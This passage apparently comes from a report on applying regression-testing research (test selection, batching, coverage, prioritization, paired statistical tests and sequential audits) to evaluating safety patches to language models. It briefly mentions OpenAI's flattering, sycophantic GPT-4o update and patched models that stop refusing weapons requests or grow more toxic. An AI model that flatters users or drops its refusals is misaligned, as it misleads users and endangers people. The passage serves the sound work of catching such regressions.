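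The 88.9% figure is uncertain. Most versions with nine or ten faults came from the same three small programs, and the researchers advise caution about results beyond eight changes. They also did not show that hiding caused the decline in each case. On the other hand, they chose faults that did not interfere with one another in the code, and real faults may overlap more. The generous scoring could also have concealed part of the decline.

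Something similar could happen with safety patches. Suppose one patch breaks a model's refusal of weapons requests and another makes the model refuse nearly everything. The model would still pass the weapons evaluation because it would refuse those requests too. If a later patch corrected the excessive refusals, the model would start answering weapons requests, and the developer would probably blame that patch instead of the one that caused the fault. Running the weapons evaluation right after the faulty patch would catch the fault, but running all 60 evaluations after every third patch could miss it.

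### A large program with too few tests

To find out whether the results held for larger software, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on DNAM, a DNA-mapping program with 205,000 lines of code. They used changes its developers had made between June 1997 and February 1998. Many of these were improvements rather than faults, so the researchers measured how many modified points in the code each selection of tests could reveal. They grouped the versions by the number of points modified since the previous version.

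| Modified points | Tests run by safe selection (%) | Modified points revealed by minimization (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 15.6 | 42.8 |
| 4–7 | 54.6 | 47.7 |
| 8 or more | 45.6 | 84.2 |

Safe selection again ran more tests after larger changes, but always far fewer than the whole suite. Tests and changes in DNAM were both concentrated in certain libraries, which probably limited the overlap between them. Minimization again improved, while running only about 3% of the tests in the last group.

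The more serious problem was that DNAM's 232 tests reached only 264 of the 1,457 modified points, or 18%. Nearly half of the tests exercised a single library that rarely changed. Three other libraries, which changed in 62% of the versions, had no tests.

The percentages for minimization leave out the points that no test reached. Safe selection's perfect score means only that it matched the full suite, which could not reveal at least 82% of the modifications. OpenAI had a similar gap because it lacked an evaluation for sycophancy. A company with such gaps may gain more from a new evaluation than from a better way of choosing among the old ones.

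### Test selection on modern projects

Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018) reviewed two decades of research on permanently shrinking test suites, a close relative of minimization. They found that every evaluation had used planted or automatically generated faults, with one fault per version, and had ignored the tests that developers add as software evolves. Developers therefore had no good evidence of which faults a smaller suite would miss in practice.

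Recent studies use real changes from much larger projects. Gyori, Legunsen and colleagues studied thousands of interconnected projects in *Evaluating Regression Test Selection Opportunities in a Very Large Open-Source Ecosystem*. In *Names Are All You Need*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026) cite that study's finding that only about 7.8% to 17.4% of tests are relevant to a typical change. These percentages are low because the software is divided into separate parts. A language model's weights are not divided this way, so a patch could affect more than the five to ten of the company's 60 evaluations that these percentages would suggest.

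In Python, shared parts can make test selection ineffective. When a test imports one module, Python also runs the set-up code of the packages that contain it, which may import many other files. A tool that tracks dependencies between files will therefore treat most tests as depending on most of the program. Wang and colleagues built NameRTS, which tracks dependencies between functions and variables instead. It starts from the names in a test, finds all code defined under those names, then repeats the search with the names used in that code. If the search reaches changed code, NameRTS selects the test.

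The evaluation used 500 commits (recorded sets of changes) from ten Python projects with up to 426,000 lines of code. For each commit, the researchers recorded which tests ran the changed code and used that as the correct answer. The figures for tests skipped and time saved by EkstaP and BabelRTS are calculated from the percentage improvements the researchers report.

| Tool | Test files skipped (%) | Testing time saved (%) | Commits with every affected test selected (%) |
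|---|---|---|---|
| EkstaP (tracks files, designed to be safe) | 7 | 3 | not given |
| BabelRTS (tracks files) | 28 | 22 | 76.6 |
| NameRTS | 69.9 | 45.6 | 99.6 |

NameRTS skipped about 70% of the test files but cut the time by only 46%. The analysis takes time, and the skipped tests may have been shorter than average, so counting skipped tests can overstate the time saved.

The chance of missing an affected test also grows over a series of commits. A tool that misses one in 23.4% of commits, as BabelRTS did, is almost certain to miss at least one over 20 commits. For NameRTS, the chance over 20 commits is about 8%. Both calculations assume that misses are independent. They do not measure how many faults would escape, because an affected test is any test that runs changed code, and most such tests will still pass.

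Another way to skip more tests is to ignore changes that do not affect what the code does. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *More Precise Regression Test Selection via Reasoning about Semantics-Modifying Changes*, added this kind of reasoning to two existing tools. Across 1,150 versions of 23 projects, the improved tools selected 41.7% and 31.8% fewer tests, with no loss in safety.

These studies confirm that test selection can save a lot of work in modern software, but they do not repeat Kim and colleagues' experiment. No study found so far both varies the testing interval on modern software and counts how many real faults each selection method misses.

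### Testing changes in batches

The closest modern work is on batch testing, in which engineers combine several changes and test them together. If the tests pass, all the changes pass. If a test fails, they look for the change responsible, often by bisection, repeatedly splitting the batch in half and testing the parts.

*Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (Fallahzadeh, Bavand and Rigby, 2023) simulated testing changes in batches, using records from Ericsson and 276 million test results from the Chrome browser. Batches of four reduced test execution by up to 75%, the maximum possible when one run replaces four. Batches that grew to include every waiting change reduced it by up to 99%.

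The savings from batching depend on how often changes fail. Fallahzadeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which batching shortened the wait for results as long as fewer than 40% of builds failed. In Chrome, about 8.5% failed. If failures are independent, a batch of four has a 30% chance of failing at that rate, and a batch of 20 has an 83% chance. Safety patches may fail more often than changes to Chrome. In the three-patch experiment by Arif and colleagues, toxicity rose after each of the later patches. With a failure rate that high, the company would do better to test each patch separately.

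These simulations cannot show whether faults hide one another. Instead of re-running tests, Fallahzadeh and colleagues assumed that a batch would fail a test if any change in it had failed that test, which rules out hiding. Bisection also works best when a single change causes the failure. In the long MEMIT series of Gupta and colleagues, the edit that seemed to break the model did much less harm when applied to a fresh copy, so searching for a single harmful edit would have been misleading.

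Some companies combine frequent small tests with less frequent large ones. According to *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025), engineers on the SAP HANA database first test each commit individually. Every day they merge the commits that passed and run a larger suite on the result. The researchers collected 23 failures of these daily batches from July and August 2022. All the commits had passed their own tests, but the larger suite may have caught faults in individual commits that the smaller one missed. Each step of the search for the cause can take several hours because the engineers have to rebuild, reinstall and retest the system.

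Engineers can also vary the interval according to risk. In *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection*, Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski (2026) simulated this for the Firefox browser's testing process. They trained language models to estimate from a commit's description and code whether it would make the browser slower or otherwise less efficient. Risky commits went to testing sooner and in smaller batches. Compared with a baseline modelled on Mozilla's current process, their best method ran 32.4% fewer tests. The average time to identify a bad commit stayed about the same, and the longest time fell by 26.2%. They estimate the method would save Mozilla about $491,000 a year.

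Firefox's performance tests resemble language model evaluations more than the pass-or-fail tests in the older experiments do. The Firefox tests produce measurements that vary from run to run, so Mozilla uses statistical tests to detect a decline, and specialists then check the alerts by hand.

The best model would rate a bad commit as riskier than a good one only about 69% of the time. Only 15 of the 2,847 commits in the test period were bad, so the results on how quickly the method finds them are based on few cases. A company with 20 safety patches a year would have far too little history to train such a model, but it could still sort patches by type, testing each round of retraining on its own and small filter changes in groups.

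## Coverage and past failures as predictors of which tests will fail

If the company runs only 15 of its 60 evaluations after a patch, it wants those 15 to include the ones that will fail. Software testers try to predict which tests will fail from coverage, which is the code each test runs, and from records of when each test last ran and how often it failed.

### Coverage and the size of the suite

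A test can't find a fault in code that it never runs, so textbooks often recommend coverage as a measure of a suite's quality. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) checked whether it is a good measure in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, using five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They built 31,000 smaller suites by drawing tests at random from each program's own suite. These had 3 to 3,000 tests, with 1,000 suites of each size per program.

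They measured fault detection with mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain one small artificial fault, such as a reversed condition. A suite detects a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on that mutant. The suite's raw score is the share it detects of all detectable mutants, and its normalized score is the share it detects of those in code it runs. If a suite runs the code containing 500 of 1,000 detectable mutants and detects 400 of them, its raw score is 40% and its normalized score is 80%.

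The researchers then compared the suites in pairs. A pair agrees if the suite with higher coverage also has the higher score. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so 1 means coverage ranks the suites in the same order as the scores do, and 0 means it predicts the order no better than chance.

τ for the raw score was between 0.79 and 0.95 when suites of all sizes were analyzed together. Among suites of equal size, τ always fell, usually to a moderate level for the raw score and a low level for the normalized score. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, τ for the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Much of coverage's apparent value therefore came from high-coverage suites having more tests. Stricter measures of coverage, such as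 counting branches taken instead of lines run, made little difference.

Results for one program, the database HSQLDB, also showed that running code is not the same as checking it. Suites with higher coverage ran more code but tended to detect a smaller share of the mutants in it (τ = −0.35 for the normalized score, with suites of all sizes mixed).

### The dispute over fixing suite size

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to comparing random suites of equal size. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a defect, and the size of the suite follows from that. Coverage and size therefore rise together, and a correlation can't show which of them is responsible for better fault detection.

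They also identify a statistical limit on the correlations such studies can find. In one example, 23 of a program's 6,068 tests reveal a certain fault, so a random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of them. Since almost every suite of that size finds the fault, there is little variation to predict, and under the usual assumptions even a perfect predictor could not reach a correlation above 0.56. This limit applies to studies of one fault at a time. Inozemtseva and Holmes scored each suite on thousands of mutants, so the limit does not explain their result, but the objection about how developers build suites still applies.

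Chen and colleagues proposed a more realistic comparison and ran it on 231 real faults. They built suites by adding a test only if it ran code that no earlier test had run, then compared them with random suites of the same size. The suites built for coverage were more likely to reveal the fault. Once no test could add coverage, choosing tests that detected new mutants worked better than continuing to choose tests for coverage. But when the researchers shrank fault-revealing suites while keeping the same coverage, many no longer revealed the fault.

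Both papers support using coverage to find untested code and to choose the next test to add, but neither supports treating high coverage as proof of a good suite or deleting a test because it adds no coverage. The company would therefore have good reason to write an evaluation for a behaviour it has never tested, but little reason to assume its suite is good once every behaviour has an evaluation.

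### Scoring an order of tests

If the company runs its evaluations in order of priority, it needs a way to tell a good order from a bad one. The standard score is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD:

APFD = 1 − (*TF*₁ + … + *TF*ₘ)/(*nm*) + 1/(2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tests, *m* is the number of faults, and *TF*ᵢ is the position of the first test that reveals fault *i*. A higher score means the order finds faults sooner.

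Suppose a patch causes three faults and the company has five tests, A to E.

| Fault | Tests that reveal it | First found in order A, B, C, D, E | First found in order E, D, A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 4th test | 2nd test |
| 2 | B and E | 2nd test | 1st test |
| 3 | E | 5th test | 1st test |

The positions add up to 11 in alphabetical order, so APFD is 1 − 11/15 + 1/10 = 0.37. In the other order they add up to 4, and APFD is 0.83, the highest possible score for these five tests. If the company had time for only two tests, it would find one fault using the alphabetical order and all three using the other.

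If only one evaluation in a suite of 60 reveals a fault, an APFD of 0.9 means finding the fault on about the sixth or seventh run, and 0.7 means about the eighteenth or nineteenth. A random order averages 0.5, or about the thirtieth run. The basic formula treats all tests as equally long and all faults as equally serious, but a company would probably rather discover on the tenth run that its model no longer refuses weapons requests than discover a small loss in arithmetic on the first.

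### Rankings on artificial and real faults

Researchers have mostly used mutants to compare methods for ordering tests. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the results hold for real faults by testing eight methods on 357 real faults from five Java programs and on mutants of the same programs. Some methods put tests with high coverage first, while others favoured tests whose text differed most from those already chosen.

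The average APFD was 0.74 to 0.90 on mutants but only 0.58 to 0.70 on real faults. The ranking of the methods also changed. Of the 28 pairs that the eight methods form, the same method did better on both mutants and real faults in 16 pairs but not in the other 12, which gives the reported τ of 0.143. After the researchers removed trivial and redundant mutants, the split was 13 to 15, and τ was −0.071. A developer who picked a method by its score on mutants would have done little better than chance.

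One method accounts for much of the disagreement. It repeatedly chooses the test that covers the most code not yet covered, and it came first on mutants and last on real faults. Without it, 16 of the remaining 21 pairs of methods are in the same order on real faults as on the full set of mutants. The differences between methods on real faults were also not statistically significant by APFD, so their true order is uncertain. When Luo and colleagues used a version of APFD that accounts for running time, the number of pairs in the same order rose to 22 of 28.

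An order of evaluations tuned to find deliberate damage to a model, such as random weight changes, may not be the best order for finding what a real patch breaks.

Different methods also find different faults. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Static and Dynamic Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (Luo, Moran and Poshyvanyk, 2016) used 30 Java programs to compare methods that rank tests from the code alone with methods that use records of running it. The top 10% of tests from the two groups had only about 25% to 30% of their detected faults in common. A developer with time for only a few tests may therefore find more faults by taking some from the top of two different rankings than by following one.

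### Rotating tests when time is short

The methods in these experiments ignore what happened in earlier rounds of testing. Kim and Porter, in *A History-Based Test Prioritization Technique for Regression Testing in Resource Constrained Environments*, proposed giving each test a priority that carries over from round to round:

*P*₀ = *h*₁, and *P*ₖ = α*h*ₖ + (1 − α)*P*ₖ₋₁

The value *h*ₖ records what happened to the test in round *k*, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old rounds lose influence. If *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, a test that fails once and then passes twice has a priority of 0.04 when α is 0.8, but 0.64 when α is 0.2.

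Kim and Porter suggested three kinds of history: whether a test had failed, whether it had run, and whether it covered functions that other tests had missed. They tried only the second. When α is close to zero, their method selects the tests that have gone longest without running, so it rotates through the suite.

The experiment used the eight C programs from the study of testing intervals. Each series ran for at most 50 rounds, with one fault added before each round. For each fault, every suite contained at least one test that could reveal it. A fault's age is the number of rounds until a test reveals it, so a fault detected immediately has an age of 1. Total effort is the number of tests run over the whole series, as a share of the number retest-all would run.

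| Method | Median fault age | Average fault age | Standard deviation | Average total effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest-all | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Minimization | 7 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Random 5% | 5 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 17.7 |
| Rotation, 5% | 6 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 12.7 |
| Random 5%, drawn from safe selection | 3 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 |

Drawing from the safe selection found the typical fault soonest, but like minimization and plain random selection, it left some faults undetected after all 50 rounds. Rotation was slower on most faults but found every one before the cutoff. In a variant where the program began with all its faults, some took more than 30 rounds to find, even though a 5% rotation runs the whole suite in about 20. Rotation guarantees that each test will run, but one fault may hide another that a test is meant to reveal.

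If the company rotated through its 60 evaluations 15 at a time, each would run once every four patches. If it instead picked 15 at random for each patch, any given evaluation would have a 32% chance of going unused for four patches in a row, and after ten patches about three would still not have run. Rotation runs no more evaluations per patch than random selection, and it limits how long each one can go unused. Because rotation does not use past failures, Kim and Porter's results give no evidence that a test that failed before is more likely to fail again.

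### Facebook's learned selection

Evidence on past failures comes from companies with large testing records. Facebook's developers submitted tens of thousands of changes to its mobile code each week, and each change could affect around 10,000 tests. The company originally ran every test that depended, directly or indirectly, on a changed file, and almost 99.9% of those tests passed. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that estimates how likely each of these tests is to fail.

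The system is a set of decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. Its inputs include the types of the changed files, how often developers had recently changed them, and how many steps separate them from the test in the map of dependencies. It also uses the test's project, the number of individual checks it contains, and its failure rates over the past 7, 14, 28 and 56 days. Without the failure rates, the system had to select about 37% more tests to catch 90% of failures. The team dropped some plausible inputs, such as the number of people who had worked on the changed files, because they made the predictions worse.

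Facebook trained the system on three months of changes and retrained it every week, holding back the latest week of results to check the predictions. To learn which failures the system would miss, Facebook also had to run the tests the system would have skipped, so it ran every dependent test for nearly a quarter of changes, at times of low demand. For each change, the system selects all tests above a chosen probability of failure, plus a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones.

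Tests that fail at random could have spoiled the training data, so Facebook re-ran each failed test up to ten times and counted a failure as real only if every attempt failed. Inconsistent results were about four times as common as consistent failures. When a version trained without this filter selected 15% of the tests, it seemed to catch about 90% of failures but caught only about 70% of the real ones.

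The same filter would be dangerous in safety evaluations. A model that gives weapons instructions once in ten attempts has a serious fault, but a developer who accepts one good result as a pass would dismiss that fault as noise. Developers need to measure how often the model fails a test instead of retrying until it passes.

In use, Facebook's system ran less than a third of the dependent tests. It reported over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes, and it halved the number of machines needed. The saving is relative to Facebook's earlier method of selecting tests, not to running every test. According to *Predictive test selection*, an article on Facebook's engineering blog, the earlier method chose as many as a quarter of all tests on average, so a third of that is about 8% of the full suite.

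Like the measure that Graves and colleagues used, the 99.9% figure counts a faulty change as caught if at least one failing test is selected, so the system may still miss other faults in the same change. Facebook could accept that because it also ran the full suite every few hours, before any release. A company that copied the selection without the full runs would take a much larger risk.

### Later results from industry

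Mozilla used to choose tests for Firefox by how often they had failed before, regardless of what had changed, so an edit to a help file triggered the same tests as a major change to the browser. Mozilla's *Testing Firefox more efficiently with machine learning* (2020) describes the replacement, a system similar to Facebook's that also considers what has changed. The new system cut test tasks by 70% on the branch where developers combine their work. The article doesn't report how many regressions were missed, so it doesn't show how this reduction affected fault detection.

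Mozilla also found that running only some of the tests on each patch makes it harder to tell which patch caused a failure. Suppose a test passes after patch 1, does not run after patch 2 and fails after patch 3. Either of the last two patches could have caused the failure, and Mozilla has to run the test on patch 2 to find out which. A model developer can do this only if it has kept a copy of each version of the model.

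Other companies have built similar systems. Google (2018) describes a classifier that predicts test results partly from each test's recent failures, and *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) reports that its system made testing 2.8 times as fast in production.

*Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for a developer with few failure records. The researchers used BMW's autonomous-driving software, the code-quality tool Teamscale and the development platform GitLab. They trained one system on past failures and another on which tests and code developers had changed together. The table gives the average percentage of faults detected (APFD).

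| Ordering method | BMW | Teamscale | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from past failures | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Learned from joint changes to code and tests | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Tests most similar in wording to the changed code | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Recently failed tests first | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Past failures were the best predictor when combined with other information. Rerunning only the tests that had failed recently was much less effective on BMW's software, where it also did worse than matching the wording. One reason is that 39% of the failing tests across the three projects had no earlier recorded failure. Similarly, a record of failures can't predict when a patch will damage an ability for the first time.

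### Neurons and lists of behaviours

Code coverage means little for a language model, because every prompt runs the same code. Neuron coverage, an attempted substitute, is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Neurons are the small units whose outputs make up the network's internal activity. If one prompt activates neurons 1 to 4 of a ten-neuron network and another activates neurons 3 to 7, the two prompts together cover 70%.

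Neuron coverage depends on the threshold and does not measure whether the output was right. A harmful request could activate the same neurons whether the model refuses it or complies. Similarly, in the HSQLDB result for ordinary software, tests ran a lot of code without detecting the faults in it. Neuron coverage also does little to help a developer choose which test to write next, since an inactive neuron does not correspond to any obvious prompt.

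A list of behaviours is easier to use than neuron coverage. The company might list refusing weapons requests, refusing reworded versions of those requests, answering harmless chemistry questions and solving arithmetic problems. If the list has 80 entries and the evaluations cover 60 of them, coverage is 75%, and the company knows to write evaluations for the other 20. Each entry also describes a result that a person can judge, which a neuron coverage score does not.

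A list includes only the behaviours people think to add. For example, OpenAI could not have learned from a coverage figure that it needed an entry for sycophancy before the flattering GPT-4o update. A behaviour can also count as covered when its only evaluation tests it badly, so the warning against using coverage as a target applies here too.

### Too few patches to learn from

A language model developer could try Facebook's approach and learn which evaluations tend to fail after which patches. The main obstacle is the amount of data required. In Jungwirth and colleagues' experiment, the system trained on failures needed five weeks of records at BMW and Teamscale, and one week at GitLab, just to match the system that used no failures. At each project's average rate, those periods would include roughly 190 to 630 failed tests and 2,600 to 13,000 recorded code changes.

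If each of the company's 20 patches broke three evaluations, it would have 60 failures a year to learn from, spread over retraining, weight edits, prompts and filters. To collect a complete record, it would also have to run all 60 evaluations after every patch, which is what it hoped to avoid. Some of Facebook's most useful inputs have no clear equivalent, because a weight edit has no file type and no distance from an evaluation. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) notes that existing selection methods respond to changes in code, not to the retraining of a component.

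Developers could pool their records, and results from software testing offer some support for this. A system trained on joint changes at Teamscale scored 0.90 on BMW's tests, almost as high as BMW's own system. But BMW's system scored only 0.75 on GitLab's tests, where GitLab's own scored 0.86. Predictions may transfer less well between language models, since in the editing experiments the same method left one model usable and ruined another.

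Ranking tests by similarity of wording needs no history, and it scored 0.75 to 0.86 on the three software projects. For a language model, the company could rank evaluations by how closely their prompts resemble those used to make the patch. This should help find damage to neighbouring prompts, which was common in the editing experiments. It would probably have missed Aya-23's 14-point drop on computer security after a patch against toxic language.

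## Experiments and statistics for detecting regressions in updated models

The company has to interpret the scores from any evaluation it runs after a patch. A fall from 82% to 80% could be damage or noise, and a score that stays at 82% could hide new failures.

### Regressions behind a steady average

Negative flips, where a new version fails an item that the old one got right, can be common even when accuracy does not change. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, then repeated the training with only the random seed changed. Average accuracy on about 400 sentence pairs was 86.03% both times, yet 4.17% of the pairs (about 17) were negative flips. When five models voted on each answer, negative flips fell to 1.23% with no change in accuracy, so much of the flipping probably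 came from chance in training.

Recent models can also improve on average while failing problems that their predecessors solved. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the five main comparisons, the new model was 4 to 20 points more accurate on average. But on one set of short programming problems, the new models failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that their predecessors had solved.

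*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, da Silva et al., 2025) tested code-writing models for regressions by checking several qualities of the code separately. Each model wrote ten programs for each of the 164 algorithm puzzles in HumanEval+ and the 1,140 practical tasks in BigCodeBench. The table shows how the share of programs with each fault changed after an update, in percentage points. A plus sign means a regression.

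| Update | Task set | Incorrect result | Syntax error | Missing import or declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin | HumanEval+ | −2.0 | +12.9 | +1.9 |
| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2 | HumanEval+ | +18.7 | +9.0 | −3.5 |
| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2 | BigCodeBench | −6.7 | +30.8 | −2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | BigCodeBench | +12.2 | +2.6 | +51.6 |

The tests used Python. Training CodeLlama on Kotlin, another programming language, led it to make more Python syntax errors, even though slightly more of its programs were correct. Merging CodeLlama with the general-purpose Llama 2, by combining their weights, produced a model that did much worse on the puzzles but better on the practical tasks. A developer who checked only correctness on the practical tasks would have approved the merged model, despite the sharp rise in syntax errors.

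Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The fine-tuned CodeLlama's gain in correctness is about three of the 164 puzzles, and Abbassi and colleagues tested the statistical significance only of differences in running time and memory use.

### Comparing two versions on the same items

The company can remove much of the noise by giving both versions the same items and counting the flips. Suppose an evaluation has *n* items, with *b* negative flips and *c* positive flips (items that were wrong before the patch and right after it). The drop in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. If the patch has not changed the model's true accuracy, the standard error, which measures how much the drop varies by chance, is

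√(*p*/*n*), where *p* = (*b* + *c*)/*n*.

If 60 of 1,000 items flip, 40 negatively and 20 positively, the drop is 2 points. The standard error is √(0.06/1,000), or 0.77 points, so the drop is about 2.6 standard errors.

If the company instead treated the scores as two independent samples with 80% accuracy, the standard error would be √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.79 points. The same drop would be only about 1.1 standard errors, well short of the usual threshold of 1.96. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever practical, because it usually gives more precision from the same data. A result of 2.6 standard errors is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't proof. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes one standard error as very weak evidence and five as beyond doubt.

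*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of this test. If a change has done no net harm, each flip is like a fair coin toss, and the chance of at least 40 negative flips out of 60 is about 0.7%.

Some scores flip between runs even when the model is unchanged. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions with a setting that should give the same answer every time. Repeating the run flipped 1.3% of the scores, and changing the hardware or the software that runs the model flipped up to 2.8%. The flips come from rounding error, which depends on the order of the calculations. Accuracy did not drop significantly in any of these runs.

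The number of flips is a poor measure of harm. In two compressed versions of the model, which store some numbers less precisely, 8.7% and 9.0% of the scores flipped. The first version was as accurate as the original, but the second lost 0.79 points of accuracy, a drop that would occur by chance only about twice in 100,000 trials.

The smallest drop that Kübler and colleagues highlight is 0.29 points, in a 70-billion-parameter model. They treat it as significant, and their main test gives a 2.5% probability of such a drop by chance. But they tested 13 compressed or pruned models. If all 13 had been as good as their originals, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would have been about 50%. Their evidence for a 0.61-point drop in another version of the same model is much stronger.

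### How small a drop an evaluation can detect

An evaluation with few items can miss a real regression. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, as about

2.8 × √(*p*/*n*).

| Items | 3% of items flip | 6% flip | 12% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points | 4.3 points |
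| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |

The company would need about 19,000 items to detect a half-point drop when 6% of items flip. In *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests, the smallest detectable difference ranges from 0.8 points on one benchmark to 8.7 on another.

Some test sets are too small to detect any drop reliably. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in 12 languages, has about 26 items per language. If a quarter of those items flip, accuracy can fall by at most 25 points, but the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 33.5 points at a stricter 1% significance level.

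Safety evaluations are often small too. Arif and colleagues tested their patches on 77 harmful requests. If a model had refused all 77 before a patch, every flip would be negative, and the exact test would reach the 5% level only with five flips, or 6.5% of the requests. One confirmed response containing usable weapons instructions is already a fault, so the company should not wait for statistical significance to treat it as one. It needs the statistics to decide whether such failures have become more common.

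### False alarms in a large suite

Suppose the company runs 40 independent evaluations on a patch that did no harm, and tests each for a drop at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. With all 60 evaluations, the chance rises to 95%, and the company can expect about three false alarms per patch, or 60 over the year.

The simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, which gives 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

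For 60 evaluations, the corrected level is 0.083%. The 2-point drop in the worked example, with a probability of 0.7%, would no longer count as significant, so the correction would also miss some real regressions. The company could instead use the 5% level as a first screen and repeat any failed evaluation with new prompts, since the old ones may have produced the drop by chance. This would reduce the average number of false alarms per patch from three to 0.15 and require a few extra runs.

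The company can also test the whole suite at once. Kübler and colleagues compare a pooled test, which adds up the flips from all evaluations, with a test of the single largest drop relative to its standard error. Suppose each of the 60 evaluations has 60 flips. In 59 of them, the positive and negative flips balance, while the last has 45 negative and 15 positive. In the pooled test, the net loss is 30 items among 3,600 flips, or half a standard error. In the largest-drop test, the damaged evaluation shows a drop of 3.9 standard errors, which remains significant after correction for 60 comparisons. In their simulations, the pooled test worked best when damage was spread across many tasks, and the largest-drop test worked best when only one task was damaged.

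### Small losses over many patches

Suppose a company tests 20 successive patches and rejects any that lowers a score by more than 2 points. If each patch lowers the score by half a point, the company will accept all 20 when it compares each version only with the previous one. If it compares each version with the original model instead, it will reject the fifth patch, which brings the total loss to 2.5 points.

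Noise makes a fixed baseline even more useful. With 1,000 items, a half-point loss at each step is too small to detect, but by the fifth patch the total loss is 2.5 points. More items will probably have flipped by then, but even if 12% have, the loss is about 2.3 standard errors. The loss may become detectable only at the fifth patch even though that patch did no more harm than the first, so the company would have to compare the intermediate versions with one another to find out where the loss came from.

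For each behaviour that a patch repairs, the company needs the version from just after the repair as its fixed baseline, because comparing later versions with the original model can hide a regression. In the three-patch experiment, the final toxic rate of 85% was lower than the unpatched model's, but 42 percentage points higher than the rate just after the toxicity patch.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* proposes checking each new configuration against earlier baselines for specific failures, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals. The text does not have to be identical between versions.

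### Testing for change as responses arrive

The paired tests assume that the company decides in advance how many items to run. If it checks the result repeatedly and stops at the first significant drop, false alarms become more common. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, present a method called behaviour shift auditing, which allows a check after every response. Both versions of the model respond to each prompt, and a scoring program rates the responses from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how the versions differ and uses this to bet on the next pair of scores. The test begins with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each prompt by

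(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / *e*^ε.

Here φ is the network's output, which stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and ε is a tolerance for small changes. The test reports a change when the stake reaches 20.

For example, suppose ε is zero and the network outputs 0.2 for the old version's score and −0.1 for the new version's. The stake is then multiplied by 1.3, and 12 such prompts in a row take it past 20. If the two outputs were swapped, the stake would be multiplied by 0.7.

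The company can check the stake as often as it likes because the network places each bet before the next scores arrive. If the two versions behave alike, no betting strategy makes a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm, meaning that the stake ever reaches 20 during the run, is then at most 5%.

The company will accept a change if no permitted network could find an average difference between the two versions' scores larger than the tolerance, ε. With ε at 0.05, each successful bet in the example multiplies the stake by about 1.24 instead of 1.3, so the test needs 15 successful bets in a row.

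Richter and colleagues first tested the method, with its tolerance set to zero, on models whose safety training they had partly removed. Even for the versions closest to the original, it detected the change within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They then trained Llama-3-8B on five groups of unrelated tasks, and its average toxicity rose every time. The largest rise came from a group that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, which made the model more toxic than one deliberately trained to refuse less. The researchers set the tolerance to the difference that a change in sampling settings makes, and the test then detected all five models in every run of 4,000 prompts. At much higher tolerances, the test usually let them pass, as intended.

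In a translation experiment, the method detected the difference between Llama-3 and Aya-23 in nearly every run after 100 samples. This was an easy case because Aya-23 was by far the better translator. The result also shows that the method detects improvements as well as losses. A successful safety patch would trigger it on the behaviour the patch was meant to change, so the method would be more useful to the company for checking behaviours that should have stayed the same.

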